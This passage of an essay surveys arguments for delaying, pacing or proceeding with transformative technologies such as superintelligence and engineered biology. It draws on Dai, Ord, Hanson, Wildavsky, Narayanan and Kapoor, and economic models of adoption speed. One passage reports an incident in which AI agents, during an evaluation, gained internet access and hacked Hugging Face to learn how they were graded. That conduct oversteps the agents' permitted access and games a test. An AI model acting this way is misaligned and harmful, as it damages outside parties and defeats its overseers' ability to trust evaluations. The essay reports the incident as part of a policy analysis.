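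One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Waiting would require more than the ordinary regulation this description suggests, because a society could meet the safety condition and still fail the condition on public support if people did not want the technology at all.

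### Control without good aims

Society could use a technology for the wrong ends even if engineers made it perfectly safe to operate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who devised an early scheme for digital money, makes this point in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), where he argues that humans cannot safely build powerful AI, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values. In his view, they have no workable moral theory, because all the main ones have serious problems, and they are bad at philosophy without realising it. He also argues that much of what they call morality is competition for status, and that flattery or a plausible argument can badly mislead them. He thinks these flaws would be hard to fix even with help from AI or higher intelligence.

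A commenter on Dai's essay gives an example of what could go wrong. Someone decides that happiness is what matters, thinking that no one could object to more of it, and sends out self-copying probes that convert the whole universe into whatever material feels the most pleasure. The probes convert their owner too, who never discovers that they wanted something else. Better control would not help, since the probes did what their owner asked and the problem was the owner's lack of judgment.

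Dai argues that people overrate their own competence, citing the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he was making money to do good. Another commenter replies that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical mistake, and this seems right. Philosophers' long failure to agree on a moral theory is better evidence. But the same commenter regards morality as a set of rules that survived because they helped groups cooperate. On that view, there may be no correct theory to find, and the real obstacle is that people are bad at coordinating on a large scale.

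Ord replied to Dai that he agreed with most of the essay and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He was not sure, though, how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. They also disagree about order, since Ord would deal with the current emergencies before people turn to reflection. Dai believes that humanity cannot be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people might settle on the wrong values early or end the process out of shared overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

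### Who could certify that society is ready

"How will we know when humans are safe?" another commenter asked Dai. Every version of the maturity-first view needs an answer, and it is hard to give one when the standard is existential security. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent per century, people have a 99 percent chance of getting through the next century, and if the risk is ten times lower, they have a 99.9 percent chance. Surviving the century would give them almost no evidence about which risk they had faced. They would have to judge from indirect signs, such as how well governments handled smaller disasters.

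A scientific consensus is easier to observe, but it can take a very long time to form. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth, and scientists took roughly eighty years to reach rough agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI research lacks an established process for forming a consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise one, drawing on the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a process might help researchers agree sooner, but they cannot measure a superintelligence before it exists, whereas climate scientists had decades of measurements to debate.

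Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would regulate AI the way governments regulate medicines, which he thinks would spare lawmakers from defining superintelligence. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he proposed that companies present evidence of benefits and harms to independent experts with no financial stake. His opponent, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, replied that aviation regulators ask for evidence about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbines, rather than proof that it will never crash. Tegmark answered that companies could choose how to make their case, as long as they showed how often a system would fail. But aviation regulators know what to ask largely because investigators have studied many crashes, and a society cannot learn this way if the first accident would destroy it.

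Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he writes that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone then has to decide what is acceptable. MacAskill has suggested that a panel of prominent scientists, including some sceptics, declare when AI has begun to accelerate its own development dramatically. Judging what machines are doing would be easier than certifying readiness in Dai's sense, which would require a panel to assess human judgment, including its own.

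The rule for combining the judges' opinions also matters. Suppose that twelve governments judge independently, and that each has a 90 percent chance of recognising a safe technology. If all twelve must agree before work resumes, they will approve a safe technology only 28 percent of the time, and may keep it from people indefinitely. If any one of them may resume alone, the decision falls to whichever government is most mistaken. When each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous technology for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 72 percent.

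### What has to happen during the wait

Ball objected most to the condition that superintelligence should wait until it was proven safe, because he could not see how the research that might prove it would continue. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

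In his debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. Under a ban, he said, only an approved group could do this, and it would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. His argument is strong against a total halt on research but weaker against one that still lets people study existing systems. Nobody knows how closely a superintelligence would resemble those systems, so it is unclear how much researchers could learn from them.

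The long reflection has a similar problem with moral knowledge. Ord is optimistic because moral understanding has improved so much over three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about it. Dai bases his hope on the same trend but calls it mysterious. If the cause of this progress is unknown, we can't tell whether it would continue during a long wait. One commenter on his essay attributes much of it to technology, because machines made slavery less useful and richer people have more time to think about right and wrong. If so, a society that halted technology might halt its moral progress too. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the related worry that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

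Dai has argued elsewhere that people need a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy* (the study of how to answer philosophical questions) that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. He may be right, but nobody can plan when a breakthrough will happen. One reply in *Wei Dai's Shortform* is that a pause of any achievable length is wildly unlikely to solve such problems. The plan to enhance researchers at least specifies what would improve during the wait, though it is the most speculative part of Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal.

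People sometimes defend waiting by its *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If humanity survives and stays uncommitted, wiser descendants can decide what to do. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing future suffering, thinks many people give this argument too much weight. In an article quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he argues that if careful, modest and compassionate people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The danger lies in futures where such people lose control, and humanity's survival alone does little to prevent those. Gloor accepts that option value counts for something, but it counts for much more if people use the wait to make it more likely that good decision-makers will be in charge.

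### When the remedy is itself transformative

Several of these proposals conflict over how people should improve. Yudkowsky and Soares would enhance human intelligence so that humanity can handle AI. In 2018, MacAskill called higher intelligence "strictly good", all else being equal. Yet Ord lists the genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that should wait until people are confident about where they are heading, which would rule out using it to help society mature first.

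Some enthusiasts have large changes in mind. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* claims that the human gene pool already contains enough variation to produce a person with a predicted IQ of around 1,700. No test could measure such a score, and adding up small genetic effects is very unreliable so far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. But a tenth of the predicted gain would still exceed the gap between an average person and almost any scientist in history. The change would also be slow, since a child born in 2028 after embryo selection would not be a twenty-five-year-old researcher until 2053.

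Moral enhancement also raises the question of who chooses the morals. A government might regard obedience as a virtue and prescribe it. The philosopher John Harris objected that people who could no longer do wrong would lose a freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so making someone kinder need not make them less free. Their answer seems right for a treatment people choose and can stop. But a voluntary treatment would hardly reach the few people who want to destroy civilisation, who worried Persson and Savulescu most.

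A society may need better judgment before it can safely use technologies meant to improve judgment. It could partly avoid this problem by taking small steps, starting with better schooling and drugs whose effects wear off, and considering heritable changes only after seeing the results. This is roughly Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct. It works best if the early steps improve judgment enough to make the later ones safer, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

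### Keeping everyone waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a long reflection would be far more oppressive than its supporters realise. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Nobody decided at a single moment to rebuild cities around the car, for example. An authority would need much more power to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

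He also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might see it as ideal, and if stopping required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt to end it. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why a humanity that could philosophise together for ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

Ord calls this an attack on a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. In *The Precipice*, he prefers the fewest binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. A global authority might enforce a short list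 of prohibitions without managing the rest of life, although it would still need inspectors.

Other defenders accept more of Hanson's picture. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter notes that most of human history was static by modern standards, so people can evidently live that way, and argues that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. Another suggests allowing any change that people could in principle reverse, however hard that might be. One objection in reply is that if there is no limit on how hard the reversal can be, it is not clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible.

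Ord's narrower rule is therefore the better defence, but it works only where a radical step is easy to distinguish from ordinary progress. Governments could forbid starships without disturbing much else. Ageing is a harder case. Another participant in the discussion doubts that any society would pay for research into Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, every treatment that let people live past 120. The same laboratories would do both kinds of work, and patients would be waiting for the results.

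## The case for going ahead and learning from use

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society becomes ready for a technology mostly by using it, whereas people who want to wait assume that the society can get ready beforehand. Nobody knows in advance everything that makes a drug or a power station safe, and people learn the rest by using it, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids use until somebody has proved safety therefore stops people from learning what they need to prove it.

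Wildavsky called this "trial without error". Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about his book, quotes his contrast between two strategies. *Anticipation* is "a mode of control by a central mind", aimed at predicting and preventing dangers. *Resilience* is the ability to cope with dangers nobody predicted and learn from them. The human body relies heavily on resilience, since it cannot keep out every germ but recovers from most infections.

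Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because anticipation uses money and attention on particular dangers, many of which never arrive, whereas wealth and general knowledge help against almost any danger. According to CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from a free-market think tank, he concluded that a safety regulation should at least save more people than it kills. A regulation can kill by making people poorer, and so less able to afford good food, housing and medical care. It can also backfire. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about.

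Wildavsky agreed, however, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He thought anticipation made sense where people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

### Problems nobody has met yet

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable, because knowledge is never complete and every solution brings new problems. He also argues that problems can be solved, because people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, though he does not promise that they will find that knowledge in time.

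Most societies in history were what Deutsch calls static. They discouraged criticism and new ideas, and changed too slowly for their own members to notice. Such a society may last for centuries, but sooner or later it meets a drought, a disease or an enemy that its traditions cannot deal with, and it cannot learn fast enough to survive. One of his examples is Easter Island, but that example is weaker now that Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) have found no sign in the DNA of past islanders that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived. The general claim is still plausible, though it is hard to test because every society fails eventually.

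Deutsch also distrusts forecasts of failure. A colleague once told him that colour television could not last, because the screens needed a rare element, europium, to produce red, and the world would run out of it. The forecast didn't account for future inventions, and engineers later replaced that kind of screen. Nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. How well a society will manage a new technology depends partly on future discoveries, so nobody can predict that either. The same reasoning undermines confident forecasts that people will cope.

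If Wildavsky and Deutsch are right, a society cannot measure its capacity to manage a technology before it starts, because that capacity is not fixed. In 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, the world had no air traffic controllers, no crash investigators and no rules for maintaining aircraft. If governments had then banned flying until society was ready, the world would still have had none of these in 1950.

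The example of aviation is convincing for foresight and control, which both improved because aircraft flew and sometimes crashed. It is less convincing for judgment, since governments have learned a great deal about storing and guarding nuclear weapons from decades of experience but still do not agree on whether anyone should ever use one.

### Counting the cost of refusal

Wildavsky criticized the attitude behind what is now called the *precautionary principle*. Strong versions of the principle require whoever introduces something new to show that it is safe. The philosopher Max More proposed a rival in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He asks decision-makers to count the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects", and to keep restrictions in proportion to the size and probability of the harm. Econlib (2007), an economics website, connects this with opportunity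 cost, arguing that the progress people never see because they prevented a change is as real a loss as the damage they do see.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his website, The Technium, that sticking with the status quo in a fast-changing world carries large hidden penalties that may take time to show.

More's principle is less permissive than it sounds. One of its rules for choosing between measures gives priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and another gives priority to irreversible harm over passing harm. These rules conflict in the very cases that worried Joy and Bostrom, such as an engineered plague or a runaway machine, because those threats are both uncertain and irreversible. The principle lists what people should consider but leaves them to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

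The popular version of this view focuses mainly on the benefits of new technology and the harm of delaying it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and named Deutsch among its patron saints. He believes that markets and innovation together produce endless progress, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

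Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that Andreessen makes a powerful case about the risks of slowing down, but spoils it by adding a list of enemies. The list includes the precautionary principle, "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the name technology companies give to the teams that deal with abuse of their products. Wildavsky could not have accepted those last two entries so easily, because learning from error needs somebody whose job is to notice errors.

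### Whether the technology really moves too fast

The arguments of Wildavsky, Deutsch and More would still hold if a technology changed the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to have their full effect. After a method is invented, companies must still turn it into products, people must adopt the products, and organisations must change how they work.

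Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of training and hiring workers. This took about forty years.

AI adoption in 2024 also looked slower than the headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

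Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's benefits and dangers come from its use, so slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. They recommend building resilience through measures such as early-warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly if a model leaked. They do support some regulation. American steamboat and mining companies competed by cutting corners on safety until governments made them bear the costs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect parts of the AI industry to need the same treatment.

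*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt, so much of the case for going ahead depends on something other than slow adoption. The danger of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what defenders do about it. The paper argues that nonproliferation could delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. It also concedes that governments have invested little in resilience so far. This is a problem for the case for going ahead, since the institutions that would have to build the resilience are the ones whose capacity is in doubt.

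Narayanan defended the framework again in July 2026, in a conference talk that AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He thought that adaptation, the slowest stage, had hardly begun even among software engineers, who took up AI early. He also reported that AI agents had become dramatically more accurate over roughly two years, but that their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliable agents are hard to put in charge of anything important, which supports his case for gradual change, but they can still do damage in the meantime.

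That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* by seeking a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. The incident is evidence against their original essay's argument that slow adoption offers protection, because the agents harmed an outside company before any customer had adopted them.

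*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This seems logically right, since sudden change could still follow a gradual start. The reply nevertheless tentatively endorses Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. It argues that if AI is abnormal, slowing down defenders while their adversaries speed up would be even more dangerous.

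### Three conditions for trial and error

The main objection to learning from use is that people can learn only from some kinds of error. Trial and error is a safe way to manage a technology if its errors meet three conditions:

- They are survivable. After the worst plausible error, enough people and institutions remain to try again.
- People notice them in time. The harm becomes visible, and people trace it to its cause, before it has grown too large to contain.
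- They are correctable. Somebody can change the technology or its use, and the change stops the harm.

A technology can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. Social media companies could alter their recommendation systems in an afternoon, and no single mistake in those systems would end civilisation. But as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes, it is very hard to attribute social harms to them, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. The cause is usually much easier to find when a car or an aeroplane fails.

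Aviation meets all three conditions about as well as any dangerous technology. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing what had gone wrong, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another broke up. The two accidents killed 56 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flights would, until the metal cracked. Designers everywhere learned from the result.

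These errors were terrible for the people aboard, but the industry survived them, everyone noticed them at once, and engineers could correct the fault. Even so, the engineers understood the first crash only after a second. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in the decade from 1968 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

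Aviation safety did not come from trial and error alone. Lawfare points out that American regulators must approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and that further rules cover pilots, maintenance and where planes may land. These rules draw on past crashes, so Wildavsky's two strategies support each other here. Aviation is therefore a poor argument for dropping checks before use.

### A pathogen is harder to learn from

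An engineered pathogen may meet none of the three conditions. Suppose each infected person infects three others five days later. The latest round of infections would number about 6,600 forty days after the first case, and about 43 million after eighty days. A short delay in noticing the outbreak could decide whether anyone can contain it, though the same delay would hardly matter with a faulty aircraft part. If people are infectious for a long time before they feel ill, doctors will detect the outbreak late.

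Mistakes with viruses are also hard to correct, because nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. In 1977 a strain of influenza reappeared that was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world, and its descendants kept circulating until 2009. The strain was fairly mild, so society could survive the probable mistake. A pathogen designed to be both deadly and contagious might leave society too damaged to learn from the mistake.

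Airlines, pilots and manufacturers all want fewer crashes, but someone who releases a pathogen on purpose wants to cause harm. Attackers can also learn from failures, so each round of trial and error may improve the attack as well as the defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay explains that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these steps. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures are sensible, and the last is a clever way to learn from an error without suffering its consequences. But all of them work by predicting a danger and preventing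 it, which Wildavsky called anticipation. Resilience after the event is too weak to rely on alone for this kind of technology.

A good record of learning from mistakes should not reassure people much about transformative technologies. A society can look back only on mistakes it survived, so its record would contain no fatal ones even if it had come close to making them.

### When refusal is the irreversible error

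Defenders of going ahead reply that refusing a technology can also be an irreversible error. A later change of policy cannot help people who have already died waiting for a treatment. A society that gives up knowledge it would have needed against a later disease, asteroid or enemy may discover its mistake too late to catch up. Deutsch thinks static societies die this way, and he suggests that if earlier periods of open inquiry, such as those in Athens and Florence, had lasted, people would by now be exploring the stars. Some economists also argue that growth can lower the risk of catastrophe in the long run.

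The reply is correct, but its strength depends on how soon the later danger might come. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a given century. By that estimate, a technology with a 1 percent chance of causing one would be as dangerous as 10,000 years of natural risks. Protection from natural disasters is therefore a good reason to develop powerful technologies eventually, but it does little to justify accepting a large risk to have them soon. Waiting is riskier than this comparison suggests, however, because people have already created other dangers, such as nuclear war.

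Deutsch's static societies suppressed new ideas in general, not just particular inventions. A society that refuses one technology but continues to argue and experiment elsewhere can still learn, although it may lose something it did not know it would need. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most of this work resumed under safety rules within a couple of years, before anyone had heard of AIDS. If the biologists had given up the technique for good, the researchers who isolated and copied HIV's genes a decade later would have lacked one of their main tools.

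## The case for going slower or in a different order

In 1974, molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without giving up the technique. People who favour pacing or differential technological development want something similar on a larger scale. Society would still get nearly every technology it would otherwise have had, but some would arrive later or after others.

### Protection first

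Nick Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought society probably couldn't stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast each technology develops and sometimes which comes first. In biotechnology, he favored promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

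Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into advice for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They wanted to speed up three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology itself, as a vaccine does. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Governments already promote substitutes by subsidising wind and solar power, which Sandbrink and colleagues took as evidence that the approach can work even after a harmful technology has spread.

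Vaccines show why the order matters. With a vaccine platform, developers can use the same production method for many diseases and change only the genetic sequence. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, though trials and manufacturing took most of the year. Suppose that small teams will be able to build a pandemic virus cheaply from 2035, but that the world won't be able to make vaccines fast enough to stop one until 2040. If the chance of a catastrophic release is 2 percent a year without fast vaccines and 0.2 percent with them, the total risk over the five unprotected years is almost 10 percent.

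If funders bring the vaccines forward by three years and regulators delay cheap virus-building by two, both arrive in 2037 and the risk up to 2040 is about 0.6 percent. Delaying both technologies by five years would leave the unprotected gap just as long and its risk at 10 percent.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology is usually good and that delay does harm, but thought people should choose its direction. He called his view "d/acc", with the *d* standing mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He would speed up air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, secure software and tools for checking information. He also wanted protection that doesn't depend on a central authority. Clean indoor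 air, for example, protects people from a pathogen whoever released it, without requiring them to wear the camera tags Bostrom described.

Buterin did not think defence would always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments might also need the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Technologies that are hard to sort

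Much research, including vaccine research, helps both attackers and defenders. In *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022), Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz warned about vaccines that use a modified virus as a carrier. Work on these vaccines can show how to get a virus past existing immunity, and it trains more people to engineer viruses. Sandbrink and Koblentz found much less of this danger in RNA vaccines such as Moderna's. "Vaccines first" is therefore too crude a rule, but funders can still choose the safer kind of vaccine.

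Forecasters can also misclassify a technology. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Almost any panel at the time would have approved them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Even a technology that sounds purely protective, such as missile defence, can be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit it in 1972, partly because a country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first.

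These objections are serious, but they don't apply equally to everything on the list. If a funder pays for an air filter that turns out to be useless, the main loss is money, and it is hard to see how anyone could use the filter to cause harm. The approach is most reliable for simple protections like this, which work against many dangers, and least reliable for a broad capability such as AI, where the same system can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. Society can't easily develop the protective uses of such a system first, so the remaining choice is mostly how fast to develop it.

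### What a delay can buy

Economists usually justify delay by its option value. Waiting has this value when people will soon know more about a technology and could not undo the decision to adopt it.

Suppose a technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. It brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, and a loss of 20 in each if it is harmful. The average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period, so a society that permanently adopts it at the start can expect a total of 2. Now suppose society will learn after the first period whether the technology is safe, even without adopting it. A society that waits will adopt it only if it is safe, and can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. By waiting, it gives up an average gain of 1 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second, so its expected total is 5 higher. Waiting is therefore better even for a society that isn't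 averse to risk.

### Adoption that starts slowly and speeds up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. It would then do damage in every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools might be one such sector, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it is clear that students are learning less.

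Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. In one numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever come has fallen to about 8 percent, and after forty years to about 3 percent.

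A sector should switch once this condition holds:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The lasting loss is the present value of what the sector would lose by being stuck, including continuing damage. The condition becomes easier to meet as μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. Sectors where misuse would do little damage switch first, and the most dangerous ones switch last.

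The best path is therefore gradual, and under reasonable conditions adoption speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would leave half of the sectors stuck with the new technology and cause damages of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about forty years. By their formula, only about 3 percent of sectors would be using the new technology halfway through that period.

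If the new technology instead improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost sixty years. Faster improvement counterintuitively slows adoption, partly because the model assumes that damages grow in proportion to productivity, since a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

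The result depends on how large the damages are. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on the case where a disaster makes the technology do more harm than good in every sector, but they also show that with smaller damages, faster growth can justify faster adoption. Their numbers are also rough, since they took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to cover lesser misuses.

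A more basic limit is that, in their model, the new technology's productivity grows at the same rate however few sectors use it. The model therefore supports using a technology slowly, but not developing it slowly. Delaying its use in schools and hospitals would not reduce a danger that starts inside the developer's own laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis also applies to the order in which sectors adopt a technology. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes the wrong firms adopt first. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. They suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while keeping the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date. This is much like differential technological development, applied to the uses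 of a single technology.

### When people learn only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms simply because time passes. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms come to light only when people use the technology. Waiting then provides no new information. The two-period example gives these expected totals:

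| How people learn, and whether they can undo adoption | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Over time; cannot undo | 2 | 7 |
| Over time; can undo | 8 | 7 |
| Only from use; cannot undo | 2 | 1 |
| Only from use; can undo | 8 | 1 |

Waiting is the better choice only when people learn over time and cannot undo adoption, which is the case Acemoglu and Lensman emphasise. If people learn only from use and cannot undo it, adopting the technology in part of the economy gives a better result than either column, because they learn something while limiting how much they cannot undo. If the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts, as Gans assumes, the best starting share in this example is about 58 percent, with an expected total of about 3.

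A society that can undo adoption may even have reason to try a technology it expects to do more harm than good. If the chance of harm rises to 40 percent, the first period brings an average loss of 2, but the second brings an average gain of 6, because society keeps the technology only if the first period showed it to be safe.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the lab, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a new social media algorithm. But he is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says that fears of catastrophe are mostly about AI more general than today's. His argument for speed doesn't extend to an engineered pathogen.

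Gans also wants governments to fund several different designs of a technology, even if one dominates the market. Otherwise, by the time the dominant design's harms appear, there may be no alternative to switch to. Collingridge also argued for keeping options open. Gans mentions nuclear power, where early choices followed military needs more than safety or efficiency and were then hard to reverse.

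### A speed limit that moves

People often learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. A drug's side effect, for example, may show up only after many patients have taken it and several years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and cannot scale it back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it has a stronger incentive than society to press ahead because it escapes some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gain.

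They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that moves as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm may expand up to the cap without paying anything, but no further. For example, a city might allow a hundred driverless taxis in the first year, then raise the cap to a thousand in the second if the accident record is good or keep it at a hundred if the record is bad.

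The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how keen it is to proceed, so it wants the rule with the best worst-case outcome. In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, fixed cap or other rule in their model can guarantee a better outcome than the adaptive speed limit. If the firm has no extra information and goes right up to the cap, society gets what it would have had with the regulator in charge. If the firm stays below the cap, it has found some reason for caution, and because the firm is keener to proceed than society is, that reason also justifies caution for society.

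The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A firm that expects the regulator to give way later may change its behaviour to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the same guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it.

Neither theorem shows that any particular technology is moving too fast. The right cap might be so high that no firm ever reaches it. The regulator also needs sensible beliefs about the danger to calculate a cap, and the power to enforce it. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out foreign rivals who ignore the limit. And the policy with the best worst-case guarantee isn't always the best on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce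 them. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because later systems caused no significant harm and people learned a great deal from building them.

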